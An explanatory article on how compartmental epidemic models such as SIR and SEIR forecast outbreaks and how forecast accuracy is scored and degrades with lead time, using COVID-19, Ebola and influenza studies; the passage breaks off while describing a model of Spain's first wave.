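# How far ahead compartmental epidemic models can forecast, and how their accuracy falls with lead time

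## Compartmental models and how their forecasts are scored

A compartmental model divides a population into groups by disease state, such as people who can still catch the infection and people who have it now, and specifies the rates at which people move between groups. Epidemiologists have used these models since the 1920s to study why epidemics grow, peak and fade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams also used them to predict its course. They fitted the models to the numbers of cases, hospital admissions and deaths that health authorities reported, and published forecasts for the coming days, weeks and sometimes months.

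The lead time of a forecast, also called its horizon, is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. Forecasts get worse as the lead time grows. It is harder to determine how fast they get worse and when they stop being useful, partly because a forecast can be accurate in one sense and poor in another.

### The SIR and SEIR equations

The simplest standard form, the SIR model, has three compartments: S people are susceptible, I are infectious, and R are resistant because they have had the disease. Each infectious person makes potentially infecting contacts at a rate β per day, but only contacts with susceptible people produce new infections, so a population of N people has βSI/N new infections per day. Infectious people recover at a rate γ, which makes the average infectious period 1/γ days. Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues (2020), in *The challenges of modeling and forecasting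 the spread of COVID-19*, write the model as three rates of change:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Whoever leaves one compartment enters the next, so the total stays at N. (Deaths count as part of the resistant group, which does little harm when the disease kills a small share of those it infects.) The SEIR model adds a compartment E for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. They become infectious at a rate a:

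dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − aE

dI/dt = aE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The letter R also stands for the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects under current conditions, and from here on it has only this meaning. In both models, R equals (β/γ) × (S/N). At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and R takes its initial value, R0 = β/γ.

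The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in infections per day. Dividing the second SIR equation by I gives r = βS/N − γ, which equals γ(R − 1). Infections therefore rise while R is above 1 and fall once it drops below 1. While r stays constant and positive, infections double every ln(2)/r days.

R measures how many people each case infects, and r measures how fast the number of infections grows. They are linked by the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the moment that person infects someone else. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains that early in an outbreak, researchers often estimate r from the incidence curve and calculate R from it. The result depends on the distribution they assume for the generation interval. If r is 0.1 per day, infections double in about a week, and SIR equations with an average infectious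 period of five days give R = 1.5. If every generation interval lasts exactly five days, the formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, R0 = e^(rT) with T the mean interval, gives 1.65 for the same r.

The gap can be much larger than that. Bertozzi and colleagues fitted both models to the same confirmed cases from California in early 2020, and estimated an R0 of 2.4 with the SIR model and 4.9 with the SEIR model. Yet the two fits were almost equally good (log-likelihoods of 43,230 and 43,233, where higher is better), and both put the peak on 16 May. They were so similar because their parameters imply nearly the same early growth rate, about 0.20 per day for the SIR fit and 0.19 for the SEIR fit. Case counts during the rise determine the growth rate r fairly well, but they determine R only if the modeller already knows the generation interval.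 Under unchanged conditions, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 would eventually infect about 88% of the population and one with an R0 of 4.9 about 99%, so models that fit past cases almost equally well can still forecast different final sizes.

### How a fitted model becomes a forecast

The modeller first fits the model by looking for values of β, γ and the initial number of infections that make its output match past data. Bertozzi and colleagues used maximum likelihood, treating each count as a random draw around the model's prediction and choosing the parameters under which the observed counts were most probable. Bayesian methods assign probabilities across a range of parameter values, and that range accounts for part of the forecast's uncertainty.

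The modeller then has to estimate the present state, meaning the number of people in each compartment on the day of the forecast. Nobody observes this directly. Gibson, Reich and Sheldon, in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, point out that reported cases are a shifting fraction of true infections, because the supply of tests and people's willingness to seek one both change. A jump in cases may come from a jump in infections or from a new testing site. One remedy is ensemble data assimilation, which runs many copies of the model and corrects their compartments as each new count arrives. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) gives a recent example.

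A forecast also needs an assumption about future transmission, which past data cannot supply. The simplest is that R stays at its latest estimate, which Bertozzi and colleagues assumed in their projections with a stochastic model related to the SIR model. Other modellers let transmission drift over time, tie it to data on people's movements, or include an expected policy change.

Holding transmission constant can also worsen the fit itself. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* compares a constant-transmission model with three models in which transmission falls as deaths mount, all fitted to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. The behavioural models fitted better in 18 of the 20 places. The constant model underestimated R0 but overestimated the total number of infections. These errors arise because, in a constant-transmission model, an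 epidemic can decline only by running out of susceptible people. If people slowed the epidemic by staying at home, the fitted model reproduces the slowdown through immunity that does not exist.

A computer runs the equations forward from the present state, using a set of parameter values and an assumption about transmission. It usually does this many times with different parameter values, and the spread of the runs becomes the forecast's range.

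The last step is to convert the infections that the equations produce into the cases, hospitalizations and deaths that health authorities count. The modeller multiplies infections by the share that testing detects, that needs a hospital bed, or that dies, and spreads the result over the delay between infection and report. O'Dea and Drake (2022), in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*, did this for all three outcomes in California, using official reports together with mobility and vaccination data. Errors in the assumed shares and delays cause errors in the forecast. In the spring of 2020, estimates of the death rate varied so much that Bertozzi and colleagues adopted 1% as a plausible figure to convert between deaths and infections.

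The counts come in two forms. An incident count is the number of new events in a period, usually a week, and a cumulative count is the running total. The choice between them affects how accurate a forecast looks. If a state has had 10,000 deaths and has 500 more in the coming week, a forecast of 250 new deaths is wrong by half. The equivalent cumulative forecast is 10,250 deaths against an outcome of 10,500, an error of about 2%.

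### Forecasts, scenario projections and hubs

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and anyone can check it once the date has passed. A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen under assumed conditions, such as the number of hospital admissions if schools close and half the population takes a booster. If the schools stay open, a mismatch between the projection and the outcome is not evidence against the model.

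*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest collection of epidemic forecasts of its time, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020. A forecast hub collects predictions from many independent teams in one format before the outcome is known, and time-stamps each one so that nobody can improve it afterwards. By May 2022 this hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. The organisers asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which should allow for every change that might come. But *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most teams made predictions that depended on explicit or implicit assumptions about policy, behaviour and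 the virus. The hub still scored these as forecasts, which seems fair, since the health departments reading them had to respond to what actually happened, whether or not the assumptions held.

Hubs also combine forecasts from several models into a single forecast, called an ensemble, and require teams to state their uncertainty. For deaths, a team in the US hub submitted up to 23 quantiles, each a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability. The full set gives a median and 11 intervals, such as the 95% interval, which runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile.

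### The flat baseline and coverage

A close fit to past data says little about how well a model forecasts. A model whose transmission rate can change from week to week can fit almost any past curve, so forecasts have to be judged on data that were not used to fit the model. *Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission using tests, cases, deaths, and seroprevalence data* (2020) reports that its model fit past test positivity data excellently and forecast well one week ahead, but that its four-week forecasts were poor when transmission was changing fast, as in the winter wave.

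The raw size of an error is also not enough to judge a model, because some weeks are easy to forecast, such as those in a month when deaths barely change. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a flat baseline. Cramer and colleagues explain that in the US hub, the baseline's median for every future week is the latest observed value, and its intervals come from the size of past week-to-week changes. Skill means accuracy relative to this baseline. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives the usual interpretation of relative error, in which a value of 0.9 means that the model's predictions were on average 10% closer to the outcome than those of the reference.

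Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a forecast's intervals. If the intervals are well calibrated, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes and 50% intervals about half. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) call a model overconfident when its intervals contain too few outcomes and underconfident when they contain too many.

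Because coverage is an average, it can be good even when the forecasts are poor. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by issuing uselessly wide intervals in nineteen weeks out of twenty and one that is sure to miss in the twentieth. A model can also have good coverage over two years even if its intervals missed in every week of the one wave that filled the hospitals.

### The weighted interval score

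Evaluators wanted one number that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. The usual choice is now the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses it with the hub's 11 intervals.

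The score starts from single intervals. Let an interval run from l to u and have a nominal level of 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty if the observation y falls outside. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from y to the nearer end: 4 times the distance for a 50% interval and 40 times for a 95% interval, because an outcome beyond the 95% interval is supposed to be rare. The WIS then combines the K intervals with the median m:

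WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2 × interval score)] ÷ (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast of next week's hospital admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 95% interval from 50 to 170. Then K = 2, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.025.

| Part of the score | 110 admissions | 180 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance from the median | 5 | 40 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 60) = 70 |
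| 95% interval | 0.025 × 120 = 3 | 0.025 × (120 + 40 × 10) = 13 |
| Sum | 18 | 123 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 7.2 | 49.2 |

Lower scores are better, and the score is measured in admissions. A forecast of 100 with no intervals would score its absolute error, 10 in the first case and 80 in the second, so the intervals improved the score both times. The WIS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

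However, the score penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. A more cautious forecast with the same median, a 50% interval from 50 to 150 and a 95% interval from 0 to 300 scores 15 when 110 people arrive and 41 when 180 do. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the cautious forecast would have the better average score only if 180 people arrived in about 49% of weeks or more. The narrow forecast would therefore do better even if its 95% interval missed the outcome in two weeks out of five.

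The WIS also penalizes overly narrow intervals only lightly when it is applied to real forecasts. Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, the US influenza forecasting challenge. Two mechanistic models (models that simulate transmission) did well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Their central estimates were good, but their intervals were much too narrow.

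Bracher and colleagues defend the leniency with an example about hospital beds. Forecast F has a mean of 60, forecast G has a mean of 80 and a tighter spread, and 190 beds are needed. F gets the better logarithmic score because its longer tail made 190 slightly more probable. G gets the better (lower) WIS, at 88.9 against 105.3 (the figures in the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues). A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was the more useful forecast, though still a bad one. The argument is reasonable for planning, but it also means that a good WIS is no substitute for checking coverage.

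Evaluators compare models by dividing one WIS by another, but teams join late, skip weeks and leave out states, and a team that forecast only the quiet summer would have a misleadingly good average. Relative WIS corrects for this by comparing models in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator computes the ratio of their mean scores on only the targets that both forecast. A model's result is the geometric mean of its ratios against all the others, divided by the baseline's result so that the baseline scores exactly 1. A relative WIS of 0.8 means about 20% less error than the flat baseline, after adjusting for which targets the model forecast.

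A relative score of 1 means that a model did as well as the reference, but the reference differs between papers. *EpiFlow* uses a statistical time-series model as its baseline, while *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of COVID-19 projections for England, compares each model with the group average rather than with a baseline. Sherratt and colleagues add that scores also depend on which simple baseline is chosen, and that there is no agreement on which is best.

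### Three tests of useful accuracy

Three tests together give "useful accuracy" a definite meaning:

1. The forecast beats the flat baseline, so its relative WIS is below 1.
2. Its intervals have close to their stated coverage. Cramer and colleagues highlight values within five percentage points, which is a workable reading of "close".
3. Its intervals are narrow enough for a named decision.

No standard score measures the third, because it depends on who is using the forecast. Suppose a hospital has staff for 120 admissions a week. With a 95% interval from 50 to 170, its manager could sensibly prepare either to close a ward or to open one. With an interval from 90 to 115, she could leave the rota unchanged. The wider interval might be good enough for someone ordering a season's supply of gloves.

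A model can beat the baseline on relative WIS even when its prediction intervals contain far fewer outcomes than they should. In the evaluation of US death forecasts by Cramer and colleagues, IHME-SEIR, a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, had a relative WIS of 0.79, clearly better than the baseline's score, which is 1 by definition. But its 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals only 25%. A health department that treated the upper end of the 95% interval as a worst case would have seen outcomes fall outside that interval about two times in five. The flat baseline had much better coverage, with 88% of outcomes inside its 95% intervals and 51% inside its 50% intervals.

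Good coverage can be just as uninformative. During selected waves in Louisiana and Michigan, the hub's ensemble forecasts were too low as the waves rose and too high as they fell, yet their 95% intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes because they were very wide. Intervals that wide reflect the forecasts' uncertainty but are not much help for most staffing decisions.

### Raw counts and the log scale

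Because the WIS is in units of cases or deaths, large numbers dominate any average of it. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur adds a hundred times as much to the total as forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured the effect in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Their regression implies that, for the hub ensemble's two-week-ahead case forecasts, the WIS is about 7.5 times as high when the predicted number is ten times as high. An average over places and weeks therefore mostly reflects forecasts for big places near their peaks. Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their averages for this reason.

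Bracher and colleagues think the weighting is right, since 200 unforeseen deaths matter more than 2. Bosse and colleagues reply that it hides the start of a wave, when numbers are still low, which decision-makers also care about. They propose taking the logarithm of both forecast and observation before scoring. The two forecasts in the example above are then equally wrong, each by a factor of two. For a forecast that starts from a known count, the error on the log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the lead time.

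Scoring on the log scale changes how over- and underprediction compare. Suppose true infections stay level at 100 a day for two weeks, while one forecaster predicts a growth rate of +0.05 per day and another predicts −0.05. After two weeks, their forecasts are about 201 and 50 infections a day. The two errors are equal on the log scale, but on raw counts the first is about twice the second, so a forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate is penalized less for guessing low.

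When Bosse and colleagues rescored the European forecasts this way, the ensemble still ranked first, but the order of the other models changed noticeably. The rescoring penalised forecasts less for continuing to rise after the peak and more for missing the start of an upswing. Once scores are averaged over many places and weeks, a model's rank on one scale is therefore weak evidence of its rank on the other.

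Very small counts cause problems on the log scale. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number first, and the results depend on how much is added. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest countries received the most weight. The flat baseline also came out worse than it had on raw counts, because its intervals often reached zero, and the difference between a few cases and none is very large on a log scale.

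## Why forecast errors grow with lead time

Forecast errors compound because infections multiply. If a model's growth rate is slightly too high, each day of the forecast adds the same proportional error to a number that earlier errors have already inflated. Forecasts also go wrong because of changes in transmission after the forecast date, chance in who infects whom, and uncertainty about how many people can still catch the disease. These errors grow at different rates, which simple algebra can approximate.

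### A wrong growth rate

If infections grow at a rate r per day but the forecaster assumes r + d, the forecast after h days is too high by a factor of e^(dh).

Modellers often think in terms of R, so it helps to translate an error in R into a value of d. During steady growth, the E and I compartments of the SEIR model both grow at the rate r. Putting dI/dt = rI into the equation for I gives aE = (r + γ)I, and putting dE/dt = rE into the equation for E gives βSI/N = (r + a)E. Eliminating E and dividing by γI leaves

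R = (1 + r/a)(1 + r/γ)

which is the relation that *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* gives for the start of an epidemic, when R equals R0.

For a disease with a latent period (1/a) of three days and an infectious period (1/γ) of five, an R of 1.3 gives a growth rate r of 0.0352 per day, and infections double every 20 days. An R of 1.4 gives an r of 0.0460, and infections double every 15 days. A forecaster who assumes R is 1.4 when it is actually 1.3 overestimates r by d = 0.0108 per day. As long as the supply of susceptible people has not begun to run down, the forecast overstates daily infections by about 8% at one week, 16% at two, 35% at four and 84% at eight. The choice of model also matters a little. In an SIR model with an eight-day infectious period, the same mistake about R gives d = 0.0125 and an overstatement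 of 101% at eight weeks.

An error of 0.1 in R is small by the standards of real outbreaks. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, fitted a model built on SEIR to Ebola cases in the Western Area of Sierra Leone. Their median estimate of the reproduction number for early December 2014 was 0.9, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.6 to 1.3, so the data did not settle whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking. (Ebola passes from person to person more slowly than COVID-19, so a given error in R does less damage per day.)

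Estimating r directly from counts is also uncertain, because the counts contain random errors. If two successive weekly counts each have a random error of 5%, the growth rate calculated from them has a typical error of 0.01 per day, about the same as in the example above. Using more weeks reduces this error, but the estimate then reflects how fast infections were growing some time ago.

### A growth rate that changes after the forecast

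Even a perfect estimate of today's growth rate goes out of date as people change their habits, schools close for the holidays, or a new variant arrives. Funk and colleagues allowed for such changes by letting the logarithm of the transmission rate take a random step every day, with a typical size that they estimated from the data.

The same idea, applied to the growth rate itself, shows how quickly the uncertainty builds up. Let the growth rate take a random daily step with standard deviation s. A step on the first day of an h-day forecast affects growth on every day that follows, so it enters the final logarithm of infections about h times. The next day's step enters h − 1 times, and the last day's only once. Independent steps add their variances, so the variance of log infections is

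s² × (h² + (h − 1)² + … + 1) ≈ s²h³/3

The standard deviation of the log error from drift in the growth rate increases with lead time to the power 1.5. Doubling the lead time therefore multiplies this error by about 2.8, compared with 2 for the log error from a constant mistake about the growth rate.

A value of s = 0.005 per day is fairly modest. In the SEIR example with R near 1, it means the transmission rate typically changes by about 4% a day. The middle column of the table is for a forecaster who knows today's growth rate exactly. It gives the factor by which the ends of a 95% band lie above and below the central forecast for infections.

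| Lead time | 95% band, as a factor either way | Actual coverage of a "95%" band that ignores drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.1 | 72% |
| 2 weeks | 1.3 | 59% |
| 4 weeks | 2.3 | 46% |
| 8 weeks | 11 | 34% |

The last column is for a forecaster who knows today's growth rate to within a standard deviation of 0.005 and holds it constant, as many models do. The forecast band accounts for uncertainty in the current growth rate but not for later changes in it. The band is somewhat too narrow at one week, and at four weeks it misses the outcome more than half the time. One should expect any model that holds transmission constant to become more overconfident as lead time grows, however well it fits past data.

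With these numbers, an error of 0.0108 in the estimate of today's growth rate affects the forecast more than drift typically does for about the first two weeks, and less after that. Better surveillance data can therefore improve a one-week forecast considerably but an eight-week forecast only a little.

Modelling transmission as a random walk gives a range for how far it might drift, but doesn't predict when it will change direction. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* describes forecasts from such a model for the simulated epidemics of the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, a competition among modelling teams. The forecasts were good when conditions stayed the same, but those made just before a peak or a further wave diverged from the data.

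### Chance

Two epidemics with identical parameters will still differ, because one infectious person happens to meet many people and another stays at home. This chance variation matters most when few people are infectious. In a rough calculation with R at 1 and an infectious period of five days, a population with I infectious people has about 0.2I new infections and 0.2I recoveries a day. Each changes the number of infectious people by one, so after h days that number has a variance of about 0.4Ih. Starting from 10 infectious people, the standard deviation after four weeks is about 11, which is more than the starting number. Starting from 1,000 people it is about 11% of the starting number, and from 100,000 it is about 1%.

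Chance of this kind adds far less error than drift to a national forecast in the middle of a wave, but it can determine the outcome at the start of an outbreak or in a small county. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* reports that random and deterministic versions of a compartmental model behave very similarly in populations of tens of thousands or more, except at the start and end of an epidemic, when fewer than ten people are infectious. In 301 of its 1,000 simulated outbreaks, the infection died out before it could take off.

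In *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023) think that forecasters underrate chance. They show mathematically that early random variation leads to more variation later, since people infected in an unlucky early cluster go on to infect others. In one of their simulated epidemics, the second wave was smaller on average than the first but had a larger variance, even though they knew every parameter exactly and included no superspreading. In their retrospective forecast from day 60 of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, adding chance to the uncertainty about parameters made the total uncertainty 1.3 times as large, though one would expect chance to matter in such a small, declining outbreak.

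In simulations of seasonal influenza, errors in the starting conditions increased forecast uncertainty more than random fluctuations during the outbreak did. In *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019) simulated 1,000 outbreaks with a compartmental model. For each outbreak, they either started the model with the numbers of susceptible and infectious people wrong by typically 10%, or added random fluctuations of 10% to the daily flows between compartments. With the fluctuations, the forecast's standard deviation stayed at about 11% of its mean. With the wrong starting numbers, it usually rose above 18% within a week and then kept rising at a rate that depended on the stage of the outbreak. Pei and colleagues concede that the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a single error at the start is hard to equate with a new one every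 day. They add that chance may matter more for diseases with fewer cases.

### The number of people still susceptible

An error in the estimated number of susceptible people makes the model's current R wrong and shifts the predicted point at which the epidemic runs short of people to infect.

In an SIR epidemic with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of five days, R is 1.4 when 70% of the population is still susceptible. If one person in 10,000 is infectious at that point, infections peak about 91 days later, when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, or 50%, and 3.2% of the population is infectious. A forecaster who uses the same R0 but believes that 75% are susceptible calculates R as 1.5. The forecast peak then comes after 77 days, two weeks early, with 4.7% of the population infectious, almost 50% above the true figure.

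Fitting the model to case data reduces the error caused by overestimating the number of susceptible people. If the forecaster adjusts the transmission rate, β, until the model matches the growth observed so far, β comes out low enough to offset the overestimate, and R stays at 1.4. The whole curve then scales with the assumed number of susceptible people, so the peak is only 7% too high and about a day late.

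The same data are much less able to rule out a wrong infectious period. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, added noise to the daily infections, and refitted the model to each of 1,000 noisy versions. The estimates lay along a line on which β − γ hardly changed, because that difference sets the early growth rate. But R0, the ratio β/γ, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01 around a true value of 3, even though the data ran until more than half the population had been infected.

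In an SIR epidemic that starts with everyone susceptible, the largest share of people infectious at once is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, according to *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*. This share is 13% for an R0 of 1.88 and 48% for an R0 of 5.01. Those R0 values are the lowest and highest from 1,000 fits, and Melikechi and colleagues chose the noise level for illustration, so most forecasters would do better.

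In *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* (2017), Pei and Shaman identified the number of susceptible people and the maximum value of R0 as the quantities to which their influenza model is most sensitive. Correcting errors in these two quantities improved retrospective predictions of peak size and timing in 95 US cities at most lead times up to ten weeks. Pei, Cane and Shaman later calculated that the growth rate of small errors depends mainly on how many people are susceptible and much less on how many are infectious. Errors introduced before the peak grew exponentially during the early phase of an outbreak, while errors introduced after it generally stayed about the same size.

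### Why the error levels off

A band that widens to a factor of 11 in eight weeks would, on the same formula, reach a factor of about 140 in thirteen. Real epidemics do not have that much room. Each infection uses up a susceptible person, so the faster an epidemic grows, the sooner it slows down. If everyone is susceptible at the start and transmission never changes, the share z of the population that an SIR epidemic eventually infects satisfies the final-size equation

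1 − z = e^(−R0 × z)

A compartmental model with an R0 of 1.3 predicts that 42% of the population will eventually be infected, and one with an R0 of 1.4 predicts 51%. A forecaster who confused the two values would be wrong by 84% about daily infections at eight weeks, but by only about a fifth about the eventual total.

Changes in behaviour have the same effect, often sooner. People take more care when hospitals fill up and less when they empty, and governments tighten and relax their rules accordingly. Penn and colleagues note that sustained fast growth is rare for these reasons, and that transmission tends to stay near the level at which each case produces one more.

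Drift widens the forecast band more slowly if each random step in the growth rate fades over time. If a step loses about 63% of its effect in two weeks, and s is still 0.005, the 95% band is a factor of 1.6 at four weeks and 2.3 at eight weeks. If the steps don't fade, those factors are 2.3 and 11. At one week the two assumptions give almost the same band, so a model's good coverage one week ahead is poor evidence about its coverage two months ahead.

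The Ebola forecasts in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics* fit this account. Its random-walk model had no mechanism to pull transmission back, and its forecast intervals became too wide and too high as the lead time grew. At longer lead times, the 50% intervals contained more than 70% of the data points, and fewer than 40% of the points were above the median.

If random changes in the growth rate fade over time, the forecast error grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing. It levels off only if high infection numbers slow growth and low numbers let it recover, which immunity and caution together tend to cause. Current conditions then become less useful for predicting the distant future, and a good forecast widens until it matches the usual spread of outcomes. For example, a sensible October forecast of influenza for a particular week in February looks much like the range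 seen in past Februaries. A new disease has no past seasons from which to estimate that range, so forecasters have to guess it.

A long-range forecast can miss by many times the actual number of cases. In the summer of 2014, one widely noticed projection put the number of Ebola cases in West Africa at up to 1.4 million by early 2015, assuming unchecked growth without further intervention. According to Funk and colleagues, the three most affected countries eventually reported almost 30,000 cases. The projection's upper figure was more than 40 times that. Funk and colleagues add that others later credited the projection with helping to trigger the international response, so it may have been useful as a warning.

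When uncertainty is greatest also depends on how it is measured. *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models* (Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, 2024) calculated the full range of random outcomes for an SIR epidemic in a population of 100. The range was widest around the peak and almost vanished very late, when the epidemic was over in nearly every outcome. Pei, Cane and Shaman instead divided the spread by the expected number of infections. By that measure, forecasts made in the 20 days before the peak looked comparatively good, because the expected numbers were so large. A hospital planning how many beds to prepare needs to know the absolute spread, which is largest around the peak, when the beds are needed.

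### Why deaths are easier to forecast than cases

Deaths come well after the infections that cause them. Suppose the delay from infection averages one week for a reported case and three weeks for a death. Most people who will die in the next two weeks are then already infected, so changes in transmission now have little effect on a two-week death forecast. A four-week forecast depends on about one week of future transmission for deaths and about three weeks for cases. With s at 0.005 and no fading, drift alone gives that forecast a 95% band of a factor of 1.1 for deaths and 1.7 for cases. The delay also varies from person to person, so each day's deaths come from infections on many different days, which makes the death curve smoother.

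Deaths lag infections by three weeks, so deaths four weeks from now reflect infections one week from now. Cases and hospital admissions reveal recent infections sooner than deaths do, which shortens the period the forecaster has to extrapolate across. With death counts alone, that period includes the past three weeks, so a four-week death forecast spans four weeks of unseen transmission.

Early in an outbreak, the number of people already infected can be very uncertain. Penn and colleagues simulated the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom with parameters that were largely known by 16 March 2020, then assumed that all transmission stopped the next day, so only people already infected could still die. Even so, chance left an uncertainty in the death toll 2.5 times as large as the actual number of deaths.

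Reporting delays make every forecast harder. During the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's patient database was updated so slowly that its counts for recent weeks were usually too low, and Funk and colleagues had to use the health ministries' daily situation reports for those weeks. If the last reliable count is a week old, a forecast for two weeks from now has to extrapolate three weeks beyond the data.

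### Sensitivity without chaos

Simple epidemics amplify small differences in their starting state, but their dynamics are not chaotic, as Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predictability*. In weather, which is chaotic, small errors in today's measurements keep growing exponentially until the forecast is no better than picking a random day from the same season.

If two SIR epidemics have the same parameters but one starts with 10% more infections, the absolute gap between them widens exponentially while both are growing, but the relative gap stays at 10%. The larger epidemic is ahead of the other by about 2.7 days if the growth rate r is 0.035 per day. Both then peak, decline and finish in almost the same state.

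In a chaotic system, each halving of the error in the starting measurements adds the same amount of lead time. For an epidemic with steady transmission, halving the error in the growth rate doubles the lead time at which the forecast reaches a given percentage error. In the SEIR example, the forecast would be 35% too high after eight weeks instead of four. Drift limits this gain because measurements made today cannot remove it.

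Epidemic models can become chaotic when transmission varies with the seasons (Pérez-Reche, Neri and colleagues, 2012, *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic*). This would limit how far ahead they can forecast, even without randomness. But Pei and Shaman treat influenza forecasts of several months as too short for chaos to emerge. At the lead times health departments usually ask about, wrong growth rates and changing behaviour are a bigger problem than chaos.

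### Quantities without a prediction horizon

Pérez-Reche and colleagues use the term prediction horizon for the lead time beyond which an epidemic forecast is too uncertain to be useful. The horizon depends on the epidemic and on the precision the user needs. With unrestrained drift and s = 0.005, it is about 25 days for a user who can accept a 95% band of a factor of two, and about 10 days for one who needs a factor of 1.2.

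In a simple SIR epidemic, two quantities have no forecast horizon, namely the probability that the infection takes hold instead of dying out, and the expected final size. Both depend on how likely people are to infect one another and not on when they do so, so uncertainty about the timing of infections doesn't affect them. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability that n initial cases die out as 1/R0^n, for R0 above 1. With an R0 of 1.3, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out 77% of the time, and one that starts with ten cases dies out 7% of the time.

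Pérez-Reche and colleagues tested the idea on a fungus, *Rhizoctonia solani*, spreading between dots of nutrient jelly. They varied the distance between dots from 8 to 18 millimetres, with six trials at each distance. They used the first ten days to estimate the probability that the fungus would reach every edge of the array by day 21. Most of their methods gave reasonable estimates. In simulations, the estimates tended to be too high when invasion was unlikely and too low when it was likely, because the estimate of transmissibility was uncertain.

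When a forecast has no horizon, its uncertainty does not grow with lead time, but it can be large from the start. *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* reports 10,000 simulations of four SEIR models. Final sizes ranged from 0 to 73% of the population when R0 was 1.2, and from 0 to 91% when it was 1.8. Minor and major outbreaks overlapped in size at 1.2 but formed separate groups at 1.8, where a forecaster who could tell which group an outbreak belonged to would know its size fairly well.

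Outbreaks that control measures keep small are harder to forecast. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, calculated how much the final size varies when R0 is below 1 and the forecaster knows the parameters exactly. When R0 is between about 0.41 and 1, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean. Drake also modelled outbreaks that grow freely until an intervention brings them under control. In both examples, the standard deviation again exceeded the mean, and the relative uncertainty increased with the delay before the intervention.

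The final size of an epidemic also changes if transmissibility changes. Pérez-Reche and colleagues expect their method to still work if transmissibility stays within the range estimated early on. A lockdown or a new variant can easily push it outside that range, and a disease that people can catch twice has no final size of this kind.

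## Tests on simulated epidemics and on fits made before the peak

A forecast of a real epidemic can fail because the case counts were wrong, because people changed their behaviour, or because the early data were compatible with several futures, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can separate these causes by simulating an epidemic, so that they know its true parameters and whole course, and then fitting a model to only the early part. They can also fit a model to a real wave at several dates and compare each forecast with what came next.

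### Spain's first wave

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, did both. Their model adds one compartment to SIR, for susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or because they stop following the rules. While few people have been infected, the growth rate t days after a lockdown begins is

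r(t) = β × [p + q × e^(−(p + q)t)] / (p + q) − γ

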